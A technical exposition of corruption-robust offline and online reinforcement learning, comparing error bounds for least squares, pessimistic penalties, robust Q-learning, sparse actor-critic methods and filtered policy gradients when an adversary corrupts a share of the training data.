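Linear regression suits step 3 because the average target is exactly linear in the features, however poor V̂_{h+1} may be. By the definition of a linear MDP, the average of r + V̂_{h+1}(s′) equals

⟨φ(s, a), θ + Σ V̂_{h+1}(s′)μ(s′)⟩,

with the sum over next states. The sum in the second slot does not depend on s or a, so it is a fixed coefficient vector, w_h. The random split ensures that V̂_{h+1} comes from different records than the ones used to fit ŵ_h, so the regression noise has mean zero. Its standard deviation is at most σ + H/2, where σ is the noise in the rewards and H/2 is the largest possible standard deviation of a value between 0 and H.

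Full coverage means that ξ, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over the clean data, is positive. With full coverage and unlimited data, the first of the two regression guarantees that Zhang and colleagues assume limits the error in the coefficients to at most order (σ + H)ε/ξ. The features have length at most 1, so each prediction is off by at most the same amount.

The rest of the proof adds up these errors. Suppose every Q̂_h is within e of the correct average target.

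1. The estimated value of the first state is at most He below the best achievable value, because each of the H steps can lower the estimate by at most e.
2. The learned policy's true value is at most He below its estimated value, for the same reason.
3. The gap between the best policy and the learned one is therefore at most 2He.

Substituting the regression error for e gives a gap of order H(σ + H)ε/ξ, which is linear in ε. The published theorem has H² in place of the first H. The extra factor of H would cover the case where all the corrupted records land in one part of the split and raise its contamination rate to Hε. In a large log, a random split gives each part a corrupted share close to ε, so the smaller bound should hold.

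The dimension d enters the upper bound through the eigenvalue ξ. The average squared length of the features is at most 1 and is split among d directions, so ξ is at most 1/d. With 50 equally common pairs, for example, ξ is 0.02 and 1/ξ is 50. When ξ equals 1/d, the best possible coverage, the published upper bound is of order dH³ε if σ is at most H, and the lower bound is of order dHε. The bounds match in d and ε but differ by a factor of H².

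### Which data satisfy the regression assumption

Zhang and colleagues treat the regression method as an *oracle*, a subroutine whose guarantee they assume rather than prove. They cite Klivans and colleagues (2018), Bakshi and Prasad, and Pensia and colleagues for guarantees of this kind.

Those results do not quite fit. The 2018 algorithm never gets below an error of order √ε. The two later ones come within logarithmic factors of a linear rate, but for normal features, which are hypercontractive with a fixed constant. In a table of 50 equally common pairs, each feature equals 1 in 2% of the records and 0 in the rest. Its fourth moment is 0.02 and the square of its second moment is 0.0004, so the constant is their ratio, 50, and it grows with the number of pairs.

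If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, however, ordinary least squares satisfies the assumption for any feature distribution with full coverage, as long as the learner first clips each reward to that range. Let x be a record's feature vector, y its target and w the correct coefficients.

1. On clean data, the average of x·(y − ⟨w, x⟩) is zero. Each of these vectors has length at most H, because x has length at most 1 and both y and ⟨w, x⟩ lie between 0 and H.
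2. Replacing an ε share of the records moves this average by at most 2Hε.
3. The same replacement lowers the smallest eigenvalue of the features from ξ to no less than ξ − ε.
4. The least-squares coefficients are therefore off by at most 2Hε/(ξ − ε).

A single record with an enormous feature vector can ruin least squares in ordinary regression. This attack is impossible here because every record, even a fake one, must contain an actual state-action pair, whose feature vector has length at most 1. The learner does not need to know ε or ξ. The bound unavoidably becomes useless as ε approaches ξ, because the adversary can then replace all the data in the rarest direction.

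When rewards have sub-Gaussian noise, the clipping range must be wider, extending about σ√(2·log(1/ε)) beyond the interval from 0 to 1. Clipping then shifts the average reward by at most order σε. The error in the coefficients is of order (H + σ√(log(1/ε)))·ε/ξ, which is still linear in ε apart from a logarithmic factor.

### How the loss grows with the horizon

For rewards between 0 and 1, multiplying the least-squares error by 2H gives a gap of at most 4H²ε/(ξ − ε). With 50 equally common pairs and H = 10, the loss is at most about 1 out of a possible 10 when ε is 0.00005, or 50 bad records in a million. At ε = 0.01 the bound is 400, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 10.

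False transitions can explain a factor of H², which false rewards do not. Suppose B gives a reward of 1 at every step but has a 1% chance each time of leading to a dead end with no further rewards. Over ten steps, a policy that always plays B loses about 0.44 on average to dead ends. If B makes up 2% of the data, an adversary with ε = 0.0002 can hide every transition to a dead end by changing the next states in the log.

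Suppose there is also a safe action that pays 0.978 at every step. Always playing it earns 0.22 less than always playing B if B has no dead ends, and 0.22 more if the adversary has hidden them. At the same ε, a committed learner loses only 0.05 to the attack on rewards. The loss from hidden dead ends is of order dH²ε as long as dHε is small, because a longer episode offers more chances to fall into one and more reward to lose afterwards. By this calculation, the least-squares bound has the right dependence on H as well as on d and ε when coverage is as even as possible, and the 2021 lower bound is too weak by a factor of H.

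### Beyond linear functions

In practice, learners often represent values with neural networks instead of linear functions. In 2023 Ye and colleagues extended the linear rate to general classes of functions in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*. In their setting, the adversary acts while the data are being collected, so a false next state changes the rest of the episode. The corruption level ζ is the sum, over all n episodes and H steps, of how far the adversary shifts the average targets.

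Their analysis begins with a step that produces a square root. Take a single decision step and ignore noise. Let f be the true function, f̂ the least-squares fit, and ζ_i the shift in record i. Because f̂ fits the corrupted data at least as well as f does,

Σ(f̂ − f)² ≤ 2·Σ|f̂ − f|·|ζ_i|.

If all function values lie between 0 and 1, the right side is at most 2ζ. The average squared error is then at most 2ζ/n, and its square root is of order √(ζ/n).

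Full coverage gives a better bound from the same inequality. Let e be the largest error at any state-action pair. Ye and colleagues call a dataset well explored if the average squared difference between any two candidate functions is at least C times their largest squared difference. The left side is then at least nCe². The right side is at most 2ζe, because no individual error exceeds e. It follows that

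e ≤ 2ζ/(nC),

which is linear in the corruption. The square root appeared only because the first calculation replaced each error by 1, its largest conceivable value.

Ye and colleagues reach the same order of error with a different method, which also helps when coverage is uneven. They give less weight to records that have few others like them, because a false target does the most harm there. In a linear model, a pair with m records has an uncertainty of about 1/√m. A tuning parameter α sets the level of uncertainty above which records lose weight. With α = 0.05, records of a pair seen 10,000 times keep their full weight, while records of a pair seen 100 times should get a weight of 1/4. Lowering the weights raises the uncertainty, so the algorithm recomputes the weights in rounds until none changes by more than a factor of two.

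For well-explored data, their suboptimality gap has a corruption term of order ζ/(nC), up to logarithmic factors. They adapted the argument of Zhang and colleagues to prove a lower bound of the same order. In a linear MDP with the best possible coverage, C is of order 1/d and both bounds become dζ/n. Setting ζ = εnH gives dHε, but the powers of H in this paper and the 2021 paper are not comparable, because the total reward of an episode is at most 1 in this paper and up to H in the 2021 paper. The theorem requires the learner to know ζ.

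A practical version estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among ten neural networks. In tests on three simulated walking and running robots, with random and adversarial corruption of rewards or movements, its average score was 2,213, compared with 1,084 for the same method without weights. But an older method scored slightly higher on one robot when only the rewards were randomly corrupted. The tests did not measure how the loss scales with ε.

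### Heavy-tailed rewards and Q-learning

Clipping preserves the linear rate because large rewards are either impossible or very rare. If the learner knows only that the rewards have variance at most σ², the smallest error any method can guarantee when estimating even a single average reward is of order σ√ε. Maity and Mitra proved that this limit also applies to Q-learning (*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, ICML 2026).

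Q-learning estimates Q from a stream of experience instead of working backwards through a fixed horizon. Episodes never end, but a reward t steps in the future counts only γ^t as much, where γ is a discount factor below 1. Total value is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest average reward, so 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of H. After each step, the ordinary algorithm updates the pair it has just visited:

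Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·(r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)).

The maximum runs over the next actions a′, and α is now the step size. A fixed policy generates the experience, so, as in offline learning, the learner cannot collect more data about an action it is uncertain about. At each step, with probability ε, an arbitrary value replaces the reward, but the next state is never corrupted.

A single huge reward would ruin the ordinary update, so Maity and Mitra replace r with an estimate of the pair's average reward, in two stages.

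1. The learner stores all the rewards it has seen for each pair and computes a trimmed mean. In their version, half of the rewards determine an upper and a lower cutoff, and the learner clips the other half at those cutoffs before averaging.
2. It compares this estimate with a threshold equal to the largest plausible average reward plus a margin for estimation error. If the estimate is beyond the threshold, the learner uses 0 instead. It also uses 0 during an initial period, until every pair has probably had enough visits.

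The threshold is necessary because the trimmed mean is accurate only with high probability. When it fails, its error can be arbitrarily large, and one such error could spread to all the other estimates. The margin shrinks as data accumulate. Maity and Mitra show that, with high probability, the learner never rejects an estimate after the initial period, so the threshold does not slow learning.

With unlimited data, the largest error in Q is at most of order

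σ√ε/(λ(1 − γ)),

where λ is the share of steps that the least-visited pair receives, and σ is at least as large as the largest average reward. The learner does not need to know the size of the rewards. In that case, the threshold uses a growing function of time, such as t⁵, in place of the unknown bound. Even if the true bound is 1,000, t⁵ exceeds it after four steps. The contamination term stays of the same order, and it also survives when successive states depend on each other. The learner then uses only every τ-th record, with τ large enough to make the records nearly independent, which increases the sampling error by a factor of √τ.

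### Two reward distributions that produce the same data

The lower bound reuses the spike construction for means, with rewards as the samples. Maity and Mitra use two MDPs, each with one state and one action. The table shows the probability of each reward for σ = 1 and ε = 0.01.

| Source of the reward | −10 | 0 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MDP, clean | 0 | 99.75% | 0.25% |
| First MDP, adversary | 50% | 25% | 25% |
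| Second MDP, clean | 0.25% | 99.75% | 0 |
| Second MDP, adversary | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Observed in both | 0.5% | 99% | 0.5% |

The true average rewards are 0.025 and −0.025. With γ = 0.9, the two values of Q are 0.25 and −0.25, and the learner cannot determine which is correct, however much data it has. In general, the two values differ by at least σ√ε/(2(1 − γ)), so the upper bound has the right dependence on ε, σ and γ.

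This proof covers only value estimation, because an MDP with one action leaves no policy to choose. Adding a second action that always gives reward 0 extends the proof to policy learning. The learner should take the original action in the first MDP and avoid it in the second, but the two MDPs still produce identical data. Committing to either action can lose 0.25, and mixing them evenly loses about 0.13. The square-root error is therefore unavoidable for policies too.

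The upper bound also contains a factor of 1/λ that the lower bound lacks. With 50 equally visited pairs, this factor is 50. It probably comes from how the proof bounds the effect of corruption, adding up a pair's reward errors as if they entered its value at every step. They enter only when the learner visits that pair, so for a pair visited in a share λ of the steps, counting only those visits should cancel the factor. Unlike the offline adversary, the adversary here cannot concentrate corruption on a rarely visited pair, because the chance of corruption is ε at every visit.

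Maity and Mitra point out that the contamination term disappears if the clean rewards contain no noise. In that case, once a pair has been visited enough times, more than half of its rewards are exactly correct, so their median is the true value. The offline adversary can make the median unreliable by corrupting half of one pair's records, which requires ε = 1/(2d) if all pairs are equally common.

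When rewards are heavy-tailed, an offline adversary could combine both attacks by placing the spike on the least-sampled pair, where the contamination rate is dε. This can hide a difference in average reward of order σ√(dε). With d = 50 pairs, ε = 0.0002 and σ = 1, the difference is about 0.1 per step, ten times the shift of dε = 0.01 that the adversary can cause with the same ε when rewards are either 0 or 1.

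## Policy learning when the data cover only some policies

The linear rate for policy learning is proportional to ε/ξ, where ξ measures how well the log covers its least-explored feature direction. In many logs ξ is close to zero. For example, a hospital's records contain almost nothing about treatments that its doctors avoid, and no estimator can make up for the missing data. But the learner may not need data on those treatments. If the log covers one good policy, a reasonable goal is to do about as well as that policy.

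The *relative condition number* κ, unrelated to the κ of linear regression, measures how well the log covers a comparison policy. Each coefficient vector w gives a ratio, which is the average of ⟨w, φ(s, a)⟩² over the state-action pairs that the comparison policy visits, divided by the same average over the clean data. κ is the largest such ratio over all w. In the tabular case, κ is the largest ratio of visit frequencies, so a policy that always picks a treatment making up 2% of the log has κ = 50. Directions that the comparison policy never visits do not affect κ, even if the log contains no data on them.

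### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Suppose a log has 10,000 records of a one-step decision, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.01, so the adversary can change 100 records. Treatment A has 5,000 records with an average reward of 0.7, and treatment B has 200 records with an average of 0.9. The adversary can shift A's average by up to 0.02 or B's by up to 0.5. A learner that picks the highest average chooses B, whose true average may be only 0.4. A *pessimistic* learner subtracts from each average a penalty as large as the possible error, which gives 0.68 for A and 0.4 for B, so it chooses A.

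If B really is worth 0.9, this learner gives up 0.2, but it never does much worse than a policy that the log covers well. In an episode with many steps, the learner again works backwards from the last step, but subtracts a penalty Γ_h(s, a) from every estimate. Suppose each penalty is at least as large as the error in the estimate.

1. After the subtraction, no estimate exceeds the correct average target. The learned policy's true value is therefore at least its estimated value.
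2. Each estimate is at most 2Γ_h too low, because the error and the penalty can both lower it by Γ_h.
3. The learned policy picks the action with the highest estimate in every state. Its estimated value is therefore at least the comparison policy's true value minus the sum of 2Γ_h along the comparison policy's path.

The suboptimality gap is thus at most twice the sum of the average penalties under the comparison policy. Penalties where that policy never goes do not affect the bound, however large they are. The bound holds for every comparison policy at once, so the learner need not know in advance which policies the log covers.

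With a penalty of this kind, Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021 that the gap is at most of order

dH²√(κε),

up to logarithmic factors, if the data are unlimited and the reward noise σ is at most H. Their lower bound of dHε is linear in ε. For κ = 2 and ε = 0.0001, √(κε) is 0.014, or 140 times ε. They suspected that closing the gap would require a better penalty.

### Two penalties from one expression

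Suppose the adversary changes rewards and next states but leaves the recorded states and actions alone. Let y_i be the amount by which it shifts the target in record i. At most εn of these shifts are nonzero, and none exceeds 2H in size. The attack changes the least-squares prediction for a pair with feature vector φ by

φᵀΛ⁻¹ · (1/n) Σ φ_i y_i,

where Λ is the average of φ_iφ_iᵀ over the log, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix that makes it invertible.

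The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality can bound this expression in two ways. We can apply it to the vectors Λ⁻¹φ and (1/n) Σ φ_i y_i. Features have length at most 1, so the average has length at most 2Hε. Without the factor of 2, this gives the *ε penalty*,

Hε · ‖Λ⁻¹φ‖.

Alternatively, we can move φᵀΛ⁻¹ inside the sum and apply the inequality across records, to the numbers φᵀΛ⁻¹φ_i and y_i. The root-mean-square of the y_i is at most 2H√ε, and that of the φᵀΛ⁻¹φ_i is at most √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). This gives the *√ε penalty*,

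H√ε · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

Zhang and colleagues introduced the √ε penalty, while the ε penalty comes from 2019 work on online learning. Only the √ε penalty can be bounded in terms of κ. The average of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ over the data is at most about d, because the matrix Λ is the average of φφᵀ. Along the comparison policy's path, the average is therefore at most about κd, so the average √ε penalty is at most of order H√(dκε). The ε penalty has no such bound, because ‖Λ⁻¹φ‖ can grow without limit as ξ approaches zero, even if κ stays fixed.

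In the tabular setting, Λ is a diagonal matrix containing each state-action pair's share ν of the data. The ε penalty is Hε/ν and the √ε penalty is H√(ε/ν). The table compares both penalties with the largest error the adversary can cause, for ε = 0.01 and in units of H, with constants omitted.

| Share of the data, ν | Largest error | ε penalty | √ε penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
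| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 100 | 10 |

The ε penalty is exactly right until the adversary can corrupt every record of the pair. After that, both penalties are too large, but the learner can cap them at H. Both are valid up to constants, so the learner can also use the smaller one for each pair.

With general linear features, the comparison is less simple. Zhang and colleagues simulated a log of a million records with ε = 0.01 and three normally distributed features, cut off in the tails. They gradually reduced the variance of one feature and averaged both penalties over 1,000 test points. With good coverage, the ε penalty was slightly above the worst-case error, and the √ε penalty was clearly larger. As the variance fell, the ε penalty rose rapidly, while the √ε penalty and the worst-case error stayed bounded. In this setup, the √ε penalty cannot average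 more than about √(3ε) = 0.17, whatever the variance. Neither penalty stayed close to the worst-case error over the whole range.

### In a table, the loss is linear

The attack on a rare direction, which produced a spurious √ε in the average absolute error, shows how partial coverage affects the error in the tabular case. Suppose one state-action pair makes up 1% of the data and the adversary corrupts all of its records, so ε = 0.01 and the estimate for that pair can be wrong by 1. A comparison policy with relative condition number κ visits the pair at most κ% of the time. In a one-step decision, the attack therefore changes the policy's estimated value by at most 0.01κ, or κε. For κ = 3 this is 0.03, whereas √(κε) is 0.17.

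Splitting the attack among pairs doesn't help the adversary, just as spreading corruption across groups could not raise the average absolute error above ε. If the corrupted entries in pair i make up a share ε_i of the whole log, they change the policy's estimated value by at most κε_i. These shares sum to at most ε, so the total change is at most κε.

A penalty on each pair does not quite achieve this bound. The adversary could have attacked any pair, so the learner must penalise every pair as if the whole attack had hit it. If the comparison policy visits m pairs, the penalties can add up to mκε. In a one-step decision, the learner can avoid the factor m by penalising whole policies. It subtracts κ(π)·ε from the estimated value of each policy π, where κ(π) is that policy's relative condition number, and picks the policy with the highest result. Its loss against any comparison policy is then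 at most twice that policy's penalty.

No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If B makes up 1/κ of the log, the adversary can hide a difference of κε in B's average reward, as in the attack on the least-sampled action. For longer episodes with bounded rewards, the ε penalty gives a bound of order H²mκε, which is still linear in ε.

### Linear features can force a square root

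The argument for tables does not extend to general linear features, because κ then compares average squares instead of visit frequencies. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best known upper bounds under partial coverage are still of order √ε, both for single learners and for two-player games. It lists as an open question whether weaker coverage raises the linear lower bound, and a small example shows that it does.

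Suppose an action is a dose z of a drug, between 0 and 1, and the average reward is 1/2 + bz. The learner knows that b is either 1/2 or −1/2. In the log, a share ε of the patients received the full dose and the rest received none. Every fully dosed patient has a reward of 1 if b is 1/2, and 0 if b is −1/2. The adversary flips each of these rewards with probability 1/2. In both cases, about half the fully dosed patients then show a reward of 1, so the log contains no information about whether the drug helps.

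Now compare the learner with two simple policies, one that gives everybody a dose of √ε and one that gives nobody any.

1. If the drug helps, the small dose earns √ε/2 more than no dose. A learner whose average dose is z̄ falls short of the small-dose policy by (√ε − z̄)/2.
2. If the drug harms, no dose is better, and the learner falls short of it by z̄/2.
3. These two losses add up to √ε/2, so at least one of them is √ε/4 or more.

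The log covers both policies well as measured by κ. The average squared dose is ε both in the log and under the small-dose policy. With the feature vector (z, 1)/√2, which includes the constant, κ is 1.82 at ε = 0.01 and 1.98 at ε = 0.0001. At ε = 0.0001, the unavoidable loss is 0.0025, more than ten times κε. A larger dose raises both κ and the loss, and the loss is of order √(κε) for any κ between 2 and about 1/ε. If the learner makes the same decision at H steps, the loss is H times as large.

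So if the learner can assume nothing about coverage beyond a bound on κ, the upper bound of Zhang and colleagues has the right power of both ε and κ, and a better penalty can improve only the factors of d and H. The example is consistent with the linear rate under full coverage, because its ξ is only about ε/2 and the bound of order ε/ξ is then uninformative. It is also consistent with the result for tables. A policy that gave the full dose to a random share √ε of patients would earn the same average reward, but its κ would be 1/√ε, and κε would again be √ε.

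The square root is a worst case over logs, and it appears here because the informative records are exactly as rare as the corrupted ones. If 1% of patients received the full dose and ε were 0.0001, the adversary could shift their average reward by only 0.01, so the effect of a dose of 0.1 would be uncertain by only 0.001. On any fixed log with finitely many kinds of record, the loss becomes linear in ε once ε is small enough.

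### Limiting the influence of unusual records

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* uses record weights, a technique called *uncertainty weighting*, to change the regression itself instead of only the penalty. According to its abstract, the corruption term is linear in the total corruption ζ under coverage of a single policy, which seems to conflict with the dose example.

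In a one-step problem, let e_i be the fitted function's error on record i, w_i the record's weight, and L the sum of w_i·e_i². The uncertainty U_i is the largest possible ratio of |e_i| to √(λ + L), where λ is a small constant. The method sets w_i to about α/U_i if U_i is above α, and to 1 otherwise.

1. By the definition of U_i, the product w_i·|e_i| is at most about α√(λ + L) for every record.
2. If the adversary shifts targets by a total of ζ, it can therefore raise L by at most about αζ√(λ + L).
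3. Solving for L shows that corruption adds at most about αζ to √L. Without weights, it could add √ζ.

The method chooses α proportional to 1/ζ, so that corruption adds no more to √L than ordinary noise does. But the smaller weights also leave the learner with less information, which increases the penalty. The resulting corruption term is ζ/n times a coverage coefficient that depends only on the situations the best policy visits.

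The coefficient in this bound contains the weights, which depend on ζ, so the bound need not be linear in ζ. In the dose example, the weights give all the fully dosed records combined only the influence of a few records, up to a logarithmic factor. The coefficient is then of order 1/√ε. Since ζ/n is of order ε, the corruption term is again of order √ε.

The theorem removes the weights from the coefficient by also assuming that the data are well explored, which for linear functions means full coverage. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists the result under uniform coverage in its comparison of known bounds. The 2023 work extends the linear rate to general function classes but does not establish it for partial coverage.

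Its adversary also differs from the strong adversary. ζ measures the size of the changes, so shifting a thousand targets by 0.001 uses as much of the budget as shifting one target by 1. The adversary can also change only the rewards and next states, not the states and actions that lead to them.

Setting α requires a value for ζ, but the researchers tuned α in their experiments. They also suggest making α proportional to 1/√n, which needs no estimate of ζ. This choice keeps the loss at the same level as with clean data only if ζ is at most of order √n. For a million records, that allows a total shift of about 1,000, or 0.1% of the records if each is shifted by the full amount. For a hundred million records, it allows only 0.01%.

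Ye, He and colleagues (2024) also assume full coverage in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*. Their learner is given the rewards and estimates the transition probabilities by weighted maximum likelihood instead of fitting values. The corruption term is linear in the total corruption and matches their lower bound up to a factor of H. They measure corruption by relative changes in transition probabilities, and the adversary cannot create transitions that are impossible in the clean process.

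### When only a few features matter

A log may have more features than records. The guarantees above are then useless, because they grow with the number of features, d. Tran and colleagues assume that at most s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, and that the learner doesn't know which ones. The adversary may corrupt a fraction ε of whole episodes.

Penalizing state-action pairs individually works poorly here. To be sure that the penalty covers the error, the learner has to allow for the worst possible set of 2s features separately for each pair. Suppose each of 10,000 features is active in one record in 10,000, and only five of them affect the reward in a one-step problem. A learner that doesn't know which five matter must apply a large penalty almost everywhere, while one that did could ignore its uncertainty about the rest.

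Tran and colleagues prove a weaker version of this for features that are each 0 or 1 with equal chance, assuming equally poor coverage in every direction. The average of the worst-case squared penalty factor then exceeds the factor for the best fixed set of 2s features by about s/λ, where λ measures coverage. But the factor for a fixed set is also about s/λ, so the worst case only doubles it. The difference is much larger in the example with rare features.

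Their alternative is an *actor-critic* method, which alternates between improving a policy and evaluating it.

1. The critic takes the current policy and considers all value functions with at most s nonzero coefficients per step that agree with a robust regression to within its error bound. It picks the one that gives the policy the lowest value at the start of the episode.
2. The actor raises the probability of actions that look good under this value function.
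3. After many rounds, the output is a policy whose gap is at most the average over the rounds.

The critic has to be pessimistic only about the starting value of one policy, because that policy is already fixed when the critic evaluates it. In value iteration, by contrast, the learner chooses actions after computing the estimates, so it tends to pick actions whose estimates happen to be too high. To prevent this, every estimate has to be pessimistic. Penalising whole policies in a one-step table removed the factor m for a similar reason.

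The power of ε depends on the regression method. Under partial coverage, a statistically optimal method has a squared prediction error of order ε, but it has to search over sets of features and is NP-hard in general. The policy's gap is then of order

H³√(κsε),

where κ now compares only directions with at most 2s nonzero coefficients. A fast regression method has a squared error of order √ε, and the gap becomes

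H³√(κs)·ε^(1/4).

At ε = 0.0001, ignoring other factors, ε^(1/4) is 0.1, while √ε is 0.01. The dose example has only two features, so it rules out a better power than √ε here too, but nobody has shown that fast algorithms can't do better than ε^(1/4).

Even with the fast regression method, the full algorithm does not run in polynomial time, because the critic must still limit the number of nonzero coefficients. Tran and colleagues note that without this limit the bound would grow like √(κd). They suspect a fast algorithm would need further assumptions about the data.

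The sampling error also falls slowly, in proportion to n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many episodes. The slow method's sampling error drops below the contamination term only once n is about s/ε², up to logarithmic factors. With s = 5 and ε = 0.01, that is 50,000 episodes before counting the logarithms.

With full coverage, both value iteration and actor-critic can run in polynomial time. The gap is of order H³s√ε/ξ. Here the square root does come from the regression method, which Tran and colleagues suspect is far from optimal. Under the same feature scaling, the older bound of Zhang and colleagues is proportional to √d·ε/ξ but requires at least d records. For s = 5 and d = 10,000, ignoring the factors of H and ξ, the sparse bound is 0.5 and the older one is 1 at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.001, the sparse bound is 0.16 and the older one is 0.1. The sparse result is therefore better only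 when ε is fairly large or there are too few records for the older method.

### Why the learner must know ε

Under full coverage, the learner needs no penalty, and ε appears only in the analysis. Under partial coverage, the learner needs a penalty that depends on ε. Zhang and colleagues used a problem with two actions and one step to prove that this dependence is unavoidable.

Suppose the log has 10,000 records. Action A₁ appears in 100 of them, all with reward 1, and A₂ appears in the other 9,900, half with reward 1 and half with reward 0. These records have two possible explanations.

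- The log is clean, and A₁ always pays 1.
- The adversary controls 1% of the log. A₁ never pays, and the adversary changed all 100 of its rewards.

An algorithm whose loss vanishes on clean data as the log grows must choose A₁. If the log is corrupted, it then earns nothing, while A₂ pays 1/2 on average. The log covers A₂ almost perfectly in this case, with κ = 1.01, so a learner who knew that ε is 0.01 would have lost very little by choosing A₂. The same construction works for any ε up to 1/2 if A₁ makes up a share ε of the log. The algorithm then loses 1/2 with probability at least 1/4. (The probability is below one partly because A₁ may by chance have more records than the adversary can change.)

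More generally, if A₁ makes up a share p of the log, the adversary can hide a loss of ε/(2p). A learner that trusts the data loses at most an amount proportional to ε under full coverage, because p stays well above zero, but partial coverage allows p to be as small as ε.

The guarantee needs only an upper bound on ε, but using one can increase the learner's loss even if the data are clean. If the true rate is zero and the learner assumes 1%, it will still choose A₂ in this example and lose 1/2 compared with always playing A₁. Since A₁ has κ = 100, √(κε) is 1 at the assumed rate, so this loss is consistent with the theorem.

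An online learner can avoid the trap by trying both actions equally often. The adversary then can't concentrate its budget on an action with only 1% of the data, and the learner can estimate each average reward to within order ε. Rarely sampled actions remain a weakness even in online learning. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) studies problems with linear rewards and no states, where the adversary corrupts rewards after seeing the learner's action. Corrupting only the rounds with a rarely sampled action multiplies the effect of each unit of corruption by the inverse of that action's sampling probability. For a known total budget C, the paper's algorithm still limits the total loss due to corruption to order dC, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound. If C is a share ε of the number of rounds, this loss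 is of order dε per round. This linear rate needs no coverage assumption about a log, because the learner collects its own data.

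## Policy gradients, demonstrations and preference data

Learning a policy often takes several estimates in a row. The learner might fit a reward, use it to estimate values, and choose actions based on those values. A step that turns an error of e into √e halves the exponent of ε, so two such steps turn an error of ε into ε^(1/4).

### Corrupted episodes in online learning

*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies an online learner, which tries out its own policies. An adversary can interfere in up to an ε share of the learner's episodes. It sees each action and the environment's response, and can then replace the reward and the next state with anything.

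They proved that every algorithm fails in some MDP. With probability at least 1/4, it does not find a policy within

ε/(2(1−γ))

of the best one, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01, and there are two treatments. A treatment that works pays 1 at every step, worth 10 in total, and one that fails pays nothing. Treatment A works in 50% of episodes, and treatment B in either 51% or 49%. In the first case, the adversary turns successes of B into failures in 1% of the episodes that use B, and in the second case it does the opposite. B then seems to work 50% of the time in both cases. The better treatment is worth 0.1 more, so a learner that tosses a coin between them loses 0.05 in both cases, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. The construction needs only two actions, so the bound does not contain the dimension d.

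For an upper bound, Zhang and colleagues analysed *natural policy gradient*, which repeats three steps.

1. The learner runs a batch of episodes with its current policy. Each episode yields a state-action pair and a noisy estimate of its value Q.
2. It fits these estimates to the features φ(s, a) by least squares, which gives coefficients w.
3. It multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η⟨φ(s, a), w⟩), where η is a step size, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

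The analysis assumes that Q is linear in the features, with coefficients of length at most W, and that episodes start from a distribution that covers the states a good policy visits. A relative condition number κ measures this coverage, much as in offline learning. After many rounds, the suboptimality gap is at most about the average over rounds of

√(4Aκe_t/(1−γ)³),

where A is the number of actions and e_t is the average squared error of the fitted values in round t. The square root appears because regression controls the squared error, while the policy's loss depends on the error itself.

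If the corrupted rewards stay between 0 and 1, the squared error of ordinary least squares is at most proportional to the share of corrupted episodes in that round. The gap is then of order

W√(Aκε/(1−γ)³).

This bound is larger when the adversary spreads corruption evenly across rounds than when it concentrates the same amount in a few. Corrupting 1% of the data in every round contributes √0.01 = 0.1, while corrupting 10% of the data in one round out of ten contributes 0.1 × √0.1 ≈ 0.03.

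The standard algorithm therefore has a square-root guarantee and can be run without knowing ε. But the other factors in the bound are large. With two actions, κ = 2, γ = 0.9, W = 10 and constants set to 1, the bound allows a loss of 1 out of a possible 10 even when ε is 2.5 in a million.

### Where the fourth root comes from

A single corrupted reward can ruin least squares if the adversary can choose rewards of any size. Zhang and colleagues' Filtered Policy Gradient therefore replaces least squares with SEVER, a robust fitting method from 2019. SEVER applies the filter for mean estimation to the records' gradients and refits after each pass. The resulting policy has a gap of order ε^(1/4).

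1. The clean gradients have bounded variance. As in estimating a mean, the surviving outliers can shift the average gradient by about √ε.
2. The squared loss is convex, and any two permitted coefficient vectors are at most 2W apart. The squared prediction error is therefore at most about 2W times the gradient error, which is still of order √ε.
3. The bound on the gap takes the square root of the squared prediction error, which gives ε^(1/4).

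Data that cover every feature direction in each round can repair step 2. The loss then curves upwards in every direction, so a gradient error of √ε moves the coefficients by only about √ε. The squared prediction error is then of order ε, and the gap is of order √ε. Clipping also helps if clean rewards always lie between 0 and 1, because it turns an unbounded attack into a bounded one.

So the fourth root matters mainly for rewards with heavy tails and data with poor coverage. The linear lower bound is also too weak for heavy tails, because the theorem assumes only that the reward noise has bounded variance, and under that assumption the spike construction from Q-learning forces an error of order √ε. With bounded rewards, the gap between ε and √ε remains open. The dose example from offline learning does not close it, because an online learner can prescribe the full dose as often as it likes.

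The guarantees also rely on a good starting distribution. Zhang and colleagues analysed a variant that explores on its own by adding a bonus to the reward in feature directions that earlier policies rarely visited. Under bounded corruption, its gap is of order d²ε^(1/7), even when the learner knows ε. With d = 10 features and constants set to 1, this is below 1 only if ε is below 10⁻¹⁴.

### Tests on simulated robots

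Zhang and colleagues added the filter to TRPO, a policy-gradient method that uses neural networks, and tested it on six control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They set ε to 0.01 and used three random seeds. In the corrupted episodes, the adversary multiplied the rewards by −δ, with δ chosen between 1 and 64 to do the most damage to each algorithm.

Plain TRPO failed on all six tasks, and δ = 64 did the most damage on each. With or without the attack, the filtered version did about as well as TRPO did on clean data. On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, plain TRPO tolerated δ up to 4. The filter caught a larger share of the bad data as δ increased, because larger outliers are easier to detect.

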